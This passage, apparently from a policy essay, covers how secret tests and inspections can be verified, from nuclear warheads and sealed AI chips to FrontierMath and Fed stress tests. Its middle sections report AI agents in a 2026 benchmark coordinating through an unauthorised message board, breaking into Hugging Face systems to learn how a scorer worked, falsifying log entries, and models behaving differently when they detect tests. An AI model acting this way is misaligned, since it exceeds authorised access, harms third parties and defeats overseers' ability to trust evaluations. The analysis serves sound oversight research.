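With a genuine warhead, every detector reads about 1,200. The inspector could have predicted that number before the inspection, so she learns nothing about the design from it. With the fake, one detector reads 1,600.

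The random scatter in the counts must not reveal anything either. A count of 1,200 neutrons typically varies by about 35, the square root of 1,200. The host creates the preload with neutrons too, so the preload and the warhead's contribution both vary at random, and their total scatters just as 1,200 neutrons would with no warhead there. If the host could instead load exactly 900 bubbles every time, only the other 300 would vary, and the total would typically vary by only about 17. An inspector who repeated the measurement could then work out from the smaller scatter how many neutrons had come through the warhead.

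### The inspector's choice

The inspector can't watch the host load the detectors, because the preloads are a negative of the secret picture. A cheating host could therefore load a set of detectors to match a fake, and those detectors would also read 1,200 everywhere.

To prevent this, the host has to present two loaded sets of detectors, a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine, and the warhead she has come to check. She decides at the last moment which set goes with which warhead. If both warheads are genuine, the choice makes no difference. If the one being checked is a fake with its own matching set, she has an even chance of putting that set behind the reference warhead, which would make both readings wrong. A cheating host would survive five rounds with newly loaded detectors only about 3 per cent of the time. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence after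 five rounds as 95 per cent.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, extend the calculation to n objects, including the reference. The host's best strategy is to present either a single fake or nothing but fakes apart from the reference, because in both cases the inspector pairs everything as the host hopes with probability 1/n. If β is the chance that the measurement misses a mismatch, the host escapes with a probability of at most

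1/n + (1 − 1/n) × β

For ten objects and β = 0.1, this comes to 19 per cent, and a second round reduces it to about 4 per cent. Presenting nine fakes is no riskier for the host than presenting one.

In this protocol, the host knows how the measurement works and what counts as a pass, and it prepares detectors for every angle and beam energy the inspector might ask for. The inspector needs to hide only which set of detectors she will put behind which object, and she can make a new choice every time.

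### Tests with simulated plutonium and metal cubes

In 2012 Glaser and colleagues simulated an earlier version of the protocol, which loaded pairs of detectors with identical random counts. The simulated protocol could distinguish a model of a warhead's plutonium core from one with 800 grams missing, one made of plutonium dioxide and one made of lead. The 2014 paper also relied on calculations.

Philippe and colleagues then tested the preloading method with real neutrons. In place of a warhead, they used a pattern of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood, with seven detectors behind it. They added up ten exposures of about four minutes each to reach an N_max of 1,191. When the pattern matched the reference, the readings varied around that number as chance would predict.

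The experimenters also tried four fakes. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing a steel cube all produced clear differences. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, because an inch of steel stops 44 per cent of the neutrons and an inch of aluminium stops 27 per cent. A deviation as large as the one they measured for this replacement would occur by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time, and they recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes this small. The experiment used one angle and one beam energy, and no nuclear material.

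### What can go wrong with a flat reading

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the protocol in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015). They considered the inspector's last-minute choice one of its most important features because it gives her confidence without access to the host's data. But they saw no way to do without the reference warhead, because if the host presented only empty containers, they would all match.

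The inspector therefore needs some other reason to believe that the reference is genuine. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* suggests that both sides visit a missile base unannounced and take a weapon at random to use as the reference. A country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes just because an inspector might pick one. The two sides then have to guard the weapon jointly for as long as they want to use it as the reference.

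A failed test can also expose an honest host's secrets. The reading is flat only if everything goes right, and any other reading reveals part of the preload. If the neutron source didn't switch on, the detectors would show the whole secret negative. A warhead slightly out of position would leave visible edges, and even errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up to a picture over many. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure helps to deter cheating. But to know that the equipment works, inspectors would also want to see it reject a fake, and the Sandia team expected that this would usually reveal secrets too.

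As a remedy, the team suggested shuffling the detectors before the inspector reads them, so she would learn that some counts were wrong but not where they came from. The team was unsure whether the spread of wrong counts alone might still reveal something.

Repeating the test also takes time, since each measurement could last from tens of minutes to several hours, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. If an honest host fails 1 per cent of tests by accident, it has an 18 per cent chance of failing at least one in 20. In a disarmament treaty, a single false alarm could cause a diplomatic crisis.

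### Choosing one device and dismantling others

An inspector can use the same kind of last-minute choice to check the equipment. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that the host and inspector make several copies of an instrument, pick one at random for the measurement, and take some of the unused copies apart afterwards. The copy that measured the warhead stays with the host, since it may contain secrets.

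Suppose the host supplies ten devices. The inspector uses one and dismantles four of the others, and she recognises any altered device that she takes apart. The host succeeds only if she uses an altered device and dismantles none. If it alters k devices, its chance of success is

(k/10) × C(10 − k, 4) / C(9, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Devices altered | Host succeeds | Inspector finds an altered device | Neither |
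|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 11% | 67% | 22% |
| 3 | 8% | 83% | 8% |
| 4 | 5% | 93% | 2% |

The host's best choice is to alter two, which succeeds about 11 per cent of the time and gets it caught in two cases out of three. A more cautious host might alter only one, because the chance of success is almost the same and the risk of getting caught is much lower.

Dismantling all nine unused devices would catch any host that altered more than one. But it would not reduce the host's best chance below 10 per cent, because the inspector might use the only altered device. To get it below that, she needs more devices to choose from. If the host supplies 20 and she dismantles eight, its best chance falls to about 6 per cent.

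These figures depend on her recognising an altered device when she sees one. That is plausible for a simple counter but much less so for a modern chip with billions of transistors.

### Random inputs that reveal tampering

Taking a device apart destroys it and may not reveal a change in software. Vavrek and colleagues tested a method that leaves the device intact. Before handing an instrument over to the host, the inspector runs it with a secret series of random settings and records the results. When she gets it back, she repeats the series and compares the results. She has to do this before the host can undo any changes. If the treaty allows it, she can also repeat the series before the warhead measurement to catch software that deletes itself afterwards.

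The team built a gamma-ray detector from a sodium iodide crystal and a small computer, and measured a weak caesium source 100 times for 30 seconds each. They varied the detector's settings and the computer's clock. Radioactive decay is random, so two runs never match exactly. The comparison therefore uses a score, averaged over 1,024 energy channels, of

(a − b)² / (a + b)

where a and b are the counts in the same channel on the two runs. Chance alone gives a score of about 1. If tampering raises a channel from 1,000 counts to 1,100, it adds about 4.8 to that channel's score. A rise from 100 to 110 adds only about 0.5, so the inspector has to measure for long enough to collect plenty of counts.

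They then attacked their own instrument with malicious code that duplicated 10 per cent of the detections between 2 and 3 p.m., when the imaginary treaty inspection was due. A host could therefore have removed a tenth of the material from a warhead without changing the reading. Because the code sat in a general-purpose software library, it would not have changed a fingerprint of the analysis program. But the secret series ran with the clock set to random times between 1 and 4 p.m., and 38 of the 100 comparisons set off the alarm, whereas none did without tampering.

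In a second attack, the code monitored the total count and added or dropped detections to bring it close to the expected value. The random settings changed the total even with no fake warhead present, so the code corrected counts that were supposed to be unusual. This time 70 of 100 comparisons set off the alarm. However, the team had to double the alarm threshold, probably because the detector's response had drifted, and the untampered instrument still produced a false alarm on its first measurement.

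The method works only if the random inputs include whatever triggers the malicious code. Vavrek and colleagues, who mention Volkswagen as a precedent, warn that code that activates only for weapons-grade uranium or plutonium would never react to caesium. The inspector would have to bring samples of those metals, which is much harder to arrange. The method also works poorly for information barriers, because an instrument that shows only one light gives the inspector almost nothing to compare.

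### A sealed referee for AI chips

The security of commercial secure enclaves depends on whoever guards the building, and two rival states might not agree on a guard. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could replace a trusted third party. The report is part of a series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

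In one design, each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt it, check it against agreed rules and sign statements about what the chip has done.

This would allow the same kind of double-blind test as the Gemini pilot, because only the sealed device could decrypt the owner's weights and the inspector's questions. The guarantee processor would encrypt the answers for the inspector or release only an agreed score. The owner could keep the machine in its own data centre and still see only encrypted traffic.

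The case has to stop the owner from opening the machine to read the questions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several ways to do this. One is to embed a fine conductive mesh in the walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which triggers the device to erase its secret keys immediately. Without the keys, the intruder can't decrypt the questions or sign false results. The device could also destroy the chip, for example by discharging capacitors through it. A battery would keep the sensors working if someone cut the power.

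A simpler casing would only show afterwards that someone had opened it, like a seal on a medicine bottle. This is enough if the inspector only wants to know whether she can trust a result. It does not protect a secret test, because the owner will have read the questions by the time she finds the broken seal. Petrie and Aarne's proposed roadmap still starts with the simpler casing, because it is quicker to build and companies will probably develop the stronger kind anyway to protect their model weights.

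Both sides also need to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. A device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result, so one dishonest manufacturer couldn't decide the outcome.

The main AI chip can remain secret because the guarantee processor can recalculate a random sample of its work. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to be powerful enough to recheck about 1/192 of the work of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. If a chip falsified 1,000 separate operations, a random sample of that size would miss all of them only about 0.5 per cent of the time. But the sample would almost certainly miss a single falsified operation, so the design also relies on the case to keep the owner from altering the chip.

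### What is still missing

In April 2025 sealed AI hardware was still a proposal, and the closest thing to a working device was a prototype that monitored a chip's power use. Manufacturers have sold tamper-responsive cases for decades, but for small security processors that produce little heat. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, as much as a small electric heater, and an attacker might be able to insert tools through any opening for air or coolant. Petrie and Aarne think a determined state could probably defeat even the best existing cases, but they could not estimate the cost per device.

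The software for automatically checking compliance with rules also needs substantial research. Even with perfect hardware, a signed result would not show whether the owner had trained the model to hide its abilities in tests. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could develop a working version for between $10 million and $100 million. Their figures for the separate projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. If the parts fit existing machines easily, deployment could follow within two to four years.

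If they don't, chip makers will have to build the parts into new designs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in leading AI development. If a chip maker started in October 2026, its new chips would displace the old ones between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne's target was deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies were planning.

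### How far the comparison with warheads goes

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is cautiously optimistic that states could verify rules about AI training. The strongest inspection systems for nuclear treaties have had no known major failures. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, inspecting AI chips would pose no worse problems than arms control has already managed. For example, states have disclosed the locations of nuclear sites and admitted foreign inspectors, and data centres are not obviously more sensitive. But states have so far given AI a lower priority than nuclear weapons, and may tolerate less intrusion from AI inspections.

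Warheads are comparable to chips because both are physical objects that are hard to make and possible to count. Models are different because they are easy to copy and change. Petrie and Aarne put the current upper end for network cards at 100 gigabytes a second, which is fast enough to copy a 1,000-gigabyte model in ten seconds. An engineer can retrain a model slightly or change its instructions in an afternoon. A warhead is probably unchanged a month after it passes inspection, but an AI service may have had four weekly updates by then.

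Software is easier to inspect than a warhead in some ways. Two copies of a model have identical fingerprints, so an inspector can compare them without a neutron beam or random error. She can also test a copy as often as she likes. She can even buy answers from the public service as an ordinary customer, which is the equivalent of taking a warhead from a missile base.

But an inspector can't confirm that a model is gone, because a host that deletes it in front of her may have another copy elsewhere. Dismantling a warhead, by contrast, leaves the host with one fewer. Counting chips helps less with finding hidden copies than with monitoring training, because running a finished model takes far less hardware; the Gemini model in the 2026 pilot needed only one chip.

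Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with secret sites. Baker describes an early system that concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, including in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb despite inspections. States then strengthened the system, and inspectors now follow up tips from intelligence agencies. AI inspectors would need similar help, because a sealed device provides evidence only about what ran inside it.

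## When the system itself looks for the test: the Hugging Face incident of 2026

A sealed device can hide a test from the operator, but the system under test still has to process it. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected test conditions, whereas a capable AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Even an honest operator can then get a misleading result. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks, went beyond recognising tests. They broke into another company's systems, apparently in large part to find out how a test's scorer worked.

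### The test and the attack

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task the model has to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. OpenAI ran the benchmark on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

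OpenAI had meant to keep its tens of thousands of agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

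According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

Both reports attribute the incident partly to tasks the agents could not solve. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests. These 198 make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

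### What the agents were after

Within hours, the agents had worked out the right flag for any task without doing the work. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also use the log of their actions to check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer, so an agent could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive a check that did not exist, and some hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

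Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. They analysed the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

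OpenAI describes the motive differently, as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions. The two accounts overlap, since an agent might have wanted the same records for either purpose. Wijk and colleagues say they did not have time to check the 100 classifications carefully. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the scope of their investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

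I think the evidence is good enough to say that many agents were investigating the scorer, but not to say exactly how many had that as their main aim.

The agents' uncertainty about the scorer discouraged them from submitting flags that would have passed, but it also gave them a reason to attack anything that might contain more information about it. An inspector who hides her scoring method therefore needs to protect it better when the system under test can use a computer.

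### Does the model know?

The ExploitGym agents' instructions made it clear that someone would grade them. In other tests, the model has to infer this. Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to judge that someone is testing it. The term covers three separate claims: that a model states that it is in a test, that it can tell tests from real use, and that it behaves differently as a result.

Researchers measure models' statements that they are being tested by reading their answers and written reasoning, usually with the help of a second model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) did this for six openly available models, each of which gave 3,000 responses to prompts from an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. No more than 0.2 per cent stated it explicitly or described adapting to the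 test.

Leading commercial models mention being tested far more often, at least in alignment tests, which check whether they act as their developers intend. In the system card Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at high reasoning effort. These percentages come from different tests and scoring methods, so they can't show which model is the most aware.

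A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model showed significant rates of evaluation awareness, and that this awareness was "not always verbalized".

### Telling a test from real use

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) directly measures a model's ability to tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the exchange was part of a real task or an assessment. Its score for a transcript is the share of its answers that point to a test, so four out of five gives 0.8.

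They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

Even an imperfect AUROC of 0.89 could be enough to spoil a test if the model, like Volkswagen's software, treats uncertain cases as tests. Suppose the model scores how likely each conversation is to be a test, and the scores for tests and real conversations follow two bell curves of equal width. The model could then break a rule in about 28 per cent of real conversations but only 1 per cent of tests. An inspector who asked 400 questions would see about four violations and underestimate the true rate by a factor of 28.

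Li and colleagues measured only whether models have the ability, not whether any of them use it like this. Their questions also prompted the models to think about tests, which a model might not do on its own. On the other hand, nobody has yet ruled out that a model might answer such questions dishonestly.

Another method examines the model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. Heidari and colleagues gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one saying it was talking to a real user and the other saying it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in internal activity between the two versions to get a direction they could look for in the model's activity on other prompts. In all six models, this signal separated an honesty benchmark from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But it hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention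 a test. An inspector who reads only a model's reasoning could therefore miss a distinction present in its internal activity.

### Does it change what the model does?

The best evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested without changing the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several of them. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues added or removed thoughts about tests in a model's written reasoning, and the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with openly available reasoning models and found small effects at most.

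When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signal that it was being tested, some misbehaviour rose. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports "modest increases", particularly in cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. The model may therefore be more willing to help with misuse outside tests than in them. But Anthropic offers another explanation, that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, the same suspicion would protect real users too, and suppressing it would make the model look worse than it is.

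A model can be trained to behave differently in tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained such a model, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Their work doesn't show how often this behavior arises by accident.

Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a test because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. An inspector who suspects that a model has recognised her test therefore doesn't know whether to adjust the result up or down. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often wrote that it was in a test.

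### What an enclave cannot hide

A model inside a secure enclave can still recognise a test from its prompts. Encrypted computing has the same limit, because it produces the same answer the model would give to the readable prompt, including any change in behaviour the prompt triggers.

Checking for substitution doesn't help either. If a model answers carefully whenever a prompt looks like a test, the same weights produce both the good test result and the worse behaviour in ordinary use, so the fingerprints match and the signed statements are true. A deceptive operator could deliberately train a model this way, creating a defeat device that passes every check on the model's identity.

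Secrecy still prevents contamination, but a model can learn from public benchmarks and papers what tests generally look like. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues which suggests that this knowledge may make models behave more safely in tests, even if they never mention being tested. New secret questions in a familiar style do little to prevent this.

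### More realistic tests

An inspector can try to make her test indistinguishable from ordinary use. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed one way to do this. The inspector takes a real conversation, deletes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one, so the user's requests are genuine.

The rest of the conversation may still contain replies by another model. Li and colleagues found that models judged conversations written by some models to be more lifelike than those written by others, and that replacing the last nine messages did not remove this difference. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, but these may not exist for an unreleased model.

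The operator holds the real conversations, so an outside inspector also has to ask for them. Asking tells the operator what the test will contain, and users may not have agreed to share their conversations. She could instead collect conversations from volunteers, as researchers have done with adverts.

Some situations are also hard to simulate both realistically and safely. A convincing test of whether an agent will attack other companies gives it something that looks like a way to reach them. In July 2026, the agents found a real way to reach other companies.

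OpenAI has since built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. The company also simulated ordinary use with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as Sol in these tasks.

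Astra may have scored zero because it behaves better or because it recognises the test more reliably. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The simulated coding tasks are probably better evidence because they resemble the model's actual work, though they are less likely to include the rare situations that cause the most harm.

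Li and colleagues suggest publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is next to its result. This would take little effort and would show readers which results to rely on least, though it would not correct the results.

### Monitoring ordinary use

An operator who monitors a model's real work doesn't need to build a test that imitates it. The operator sees how the model behaves when it recognises that the work is real, and a model that mistakes the work for a test will behave as it does in tests. If a model behaves well only because it expects to be watched, permanent monitoring makes that expectation correct.

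After the attack, OpenAI tried its coding product's review system on some of the agents' records. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. With the product's normal instructions and software, models broke into out-of-scope systems less than 1 per cent as often as in the bare research setting. Tests without safeguards may therefore overstate how often customers would see such behaviour, whereas Volkswagen's emissions tests understated how much its cars polluted on the road.

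OpenAI's monitoring during the test did not stop the attack. On 27 June an alert had led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using a message board, and the staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity from the July attack until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked out the remaining agents.

The system under test may also tamper with the record. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, all of them small and obvious experiments. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different copies of the logs. Either way, an inspector should rely on a log kept outside the machine the agent can use.

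She also can't rely on reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI says Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Forkast reports that monitoring Astra's actions alone works better than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor that checks what an agent does may remain useful longer than one that checks what it writes about its plans.

If the inspector can get a random sample of real conversations, she can compare how often the model breaks the rule in them with how often it does so in similar test questions. Portland did something like this when it compared its undercover rides with inspections at the airport. A rate of 1 per cent in tests and 5 per cent in real use would be reason to distrust the tests, even if the model never mentioned being tested. The comparison works only for fairly common violations. If a dangerous action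 occurs once in a million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. To catch it, someone has to monitor every conversation, and usually only the operator can.

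## What secrecy costs: FrontierMath and the US bank stress tests

Hiding a test from the operator also hides it from people who might have noticed its errors. Undetected errors lowered AI models' scores on FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, for more than a year. American banks had a related complaint about the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which determined how much capital the banks needed using models they couldn't see.

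### Who could see FrontierMath

The research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. Epoch AI kept almost all of them private to prevent contamination. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email, according to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

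On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath. No earlier model had scored more than 2 per cent. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper for the first time that same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many of the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark had not known about that support.

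Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to most. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the relationship publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. It could have told all the contributors that an AI company was paying, but told only some.

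OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept even a written promise. Other readers of the LessWrong post pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by testing many experimental models on them and developing the designs that scored best. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did either.

To remedy this, Epoch AI withheld the solutions to 50 problems. The economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own and see the problems (Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*). A company that can read a problem can pay a mathematician to solve it. By 2026 Epoch AI was also withholding some problems completely. Its report *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the numbers, along with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems.

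| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| OpenAI had problem and solution | 237 | 28 |
| OpenAI had problem only | 53 | 0 |
| OpenAI had neither | 0 | 20 |
| Score where OpenAI had the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| Score on the rest | 42% | 55% |

If OpenAI's access had inflated the model's score, the model should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It did better on them in Tiers 1–3 but not in Tier 4, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, because with 53 held-out problems, the gap in Tiers 1–3 would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant.

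### Errors in 42 per cent of the problems

In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected two private Tier 4 problems, one that its grading software had mishandled and one that was misstated (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). On 12 June Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and dropped another 12, together 42 per cent of the total (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

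Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed similar. The old version had therefore ranked the models reasonably well but understated how good they all were. Understated scores matter more in a compliance test, because it has a pass mark. If the answer key were wrong for a third of a regulator's 400 questions, a perfect system would score about 67 per cent and fail a test with a pass mark of 80.

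Errors in a secret test last longer because fewer people can find them. Suppose each qualified reader has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular mistake. Two reviewers will both miss it about 90 per cent of the time, but 100 readers will all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time.

Outside mathematicians who could have checked the FrontierMath problems couldn't see them. Rival AI companies had a motive to look for errors that lowered their scores, but received only the scores. OpenAI had the same motive and could read most of the solutions, yet the errors remained. Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's written permission to show the commissioned problems to independent checkers, even though the test was used to evaluate OpenAI's models.

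Secrecy doesn't explain all the mistakes. One of the few public problems also contained a mistake until January 2026, although several models had correctly answered the question as written. AI models that could solve only 2 per cent of the problems in 2024 would have been little use for checking them. Better models can now do some of the checking that outside readers would do if the problems were public, but an inspector who uses a commercial model has to send her questions to its developer.

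### The bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets by estimating their losses in a hypothetical severe recession. The result determines part of a bank's capital requirement, the amount of money from shareholders it must have to absorb losses. For a bank with $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, each percentage point added to the requirement means another $5 billion of capital.

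The Fed published the recession scenarios and a description of its models, but not the complete equations that turned a scenario into losses. It gave two main reasons. A bank that knew the equations could buy assets whose risks the equations underestimated, which would improve its result without making it safer. Banks might also replace their own models with the Fed's, and then they would all overlook the same risks.

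On 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other business groups sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule takes effect. They argued that the models and scenarios were rules because they determined binding capital requirements, and that the Fed had adopted them without following this process. They also complained that the requirements changed unpredictably from year to year.

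The day before the lawsuit, the Fed had said it would seek comment on changes to the test, citing developments in administrative law. Its October 2025 proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, invited comments on the models. Under it, the Fed would publish the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and consult the public on the scenarios every year and before any material change to the models. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, regretted that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

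The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in February that existing capital buffers would stay in place until 2027, when it could calculate new ones using models that reflected the comments. It used its previously published method for the 2026 test, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). On 30 September the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the reforms. The board voted six to one for the changes, which include averaging each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

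On 3 December the bank groups told the court they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). They said the Fed now disclosed the models' factors, equations, variables and coefficients before the test (CFi.CN, 2026, *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大*). Because they withdrew, the court never decided whether the secret models had been unlawful.

The banks had a better argument against secret testing than most operators do. A learner driver knows the traffic laws before the test, but a bank couldn't calculate how much capital a new kind of loan would require because the hidden model was effectively the rule.

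But publishing a model also has risks. Before the financial crisis, another US regulator applied a stress test with public details to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen found that the regulator never updated the model's parameters while the rule was in force. Both companies met the rule's capital requirement in mid-2008, a few months before the government had to take them over. The Fed's duty to consult before each material change could similarly discourage it from updating its models.

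The Fed has kept one safeguard against banks that tune their investments to a single scenario. Each year it will test banks against two sudden shocks to global markets and count whichever causes the larger loss, CFi.CN reports. All 32 banks passed in 2026, but that is no evidence of how they will adapt to models they have studied.

### When an announced test works better

Even an inspector with a flawless test may get more compliance by announcing it. The economist Edward Lazear compared tests to speed traps in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). If police are few and fines are low, drivers who don't know where the police are will speed everywhere, and announcing the locations slows them down on those roads. But if the fines are high enough, hiding the police makes drivers slow down everywhere.

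Suppose an operator has ten duties, and obeying each one costs $1 million. The inspector can check only two. The table shows how many duties the operator obeys if it chooses whatever costs less.

| What the inspector does | Fine of $3 million | Fine of $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Announces both checks | 2 | 2 |
| Hides both checks | 0 | 10 |
| Announces one and hides one | 1 | 1 |

If she hides both checks, each of the ten duties has a one in five chance of being checked. A $3 million fine then costs the operator an average of $0.6 million for each duty it ignores, which is less than the cost of obeying. An $8 million fine costs it an average of $1.6 million, which is more than the cost of obeying, so it obeys all ten. Hiding the checks works better once the fine exceeds $5 million.

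The compromise in the last row does badly because the one hidden check could fall on any of nine duties. Even with the larger fine, ignoring a duty costs only $0.89 million on average.

The cost of obeying matters as much as the fine. If each duty cost only $0.5 million, the operator would obey all ten under hidden checks even with the $3 million fine. Lazear concludes that pupils who find learning difficult should know what will be on the exam, while a less predictable exam is better for those who learn easily. Secrecy works better when penalties are very large, such as the EU's fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or the refusal of approval for a car. In this example, a fine below $1 million would not change the operator's behaviour, whether or not the inspector announced her checks.

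Lazear's argument for announcing checks also assumes that an operator who prepares for a check actually fulfills the duty. An announced test is of little use against an operator that can comply only during the test, as Volkswagen did.

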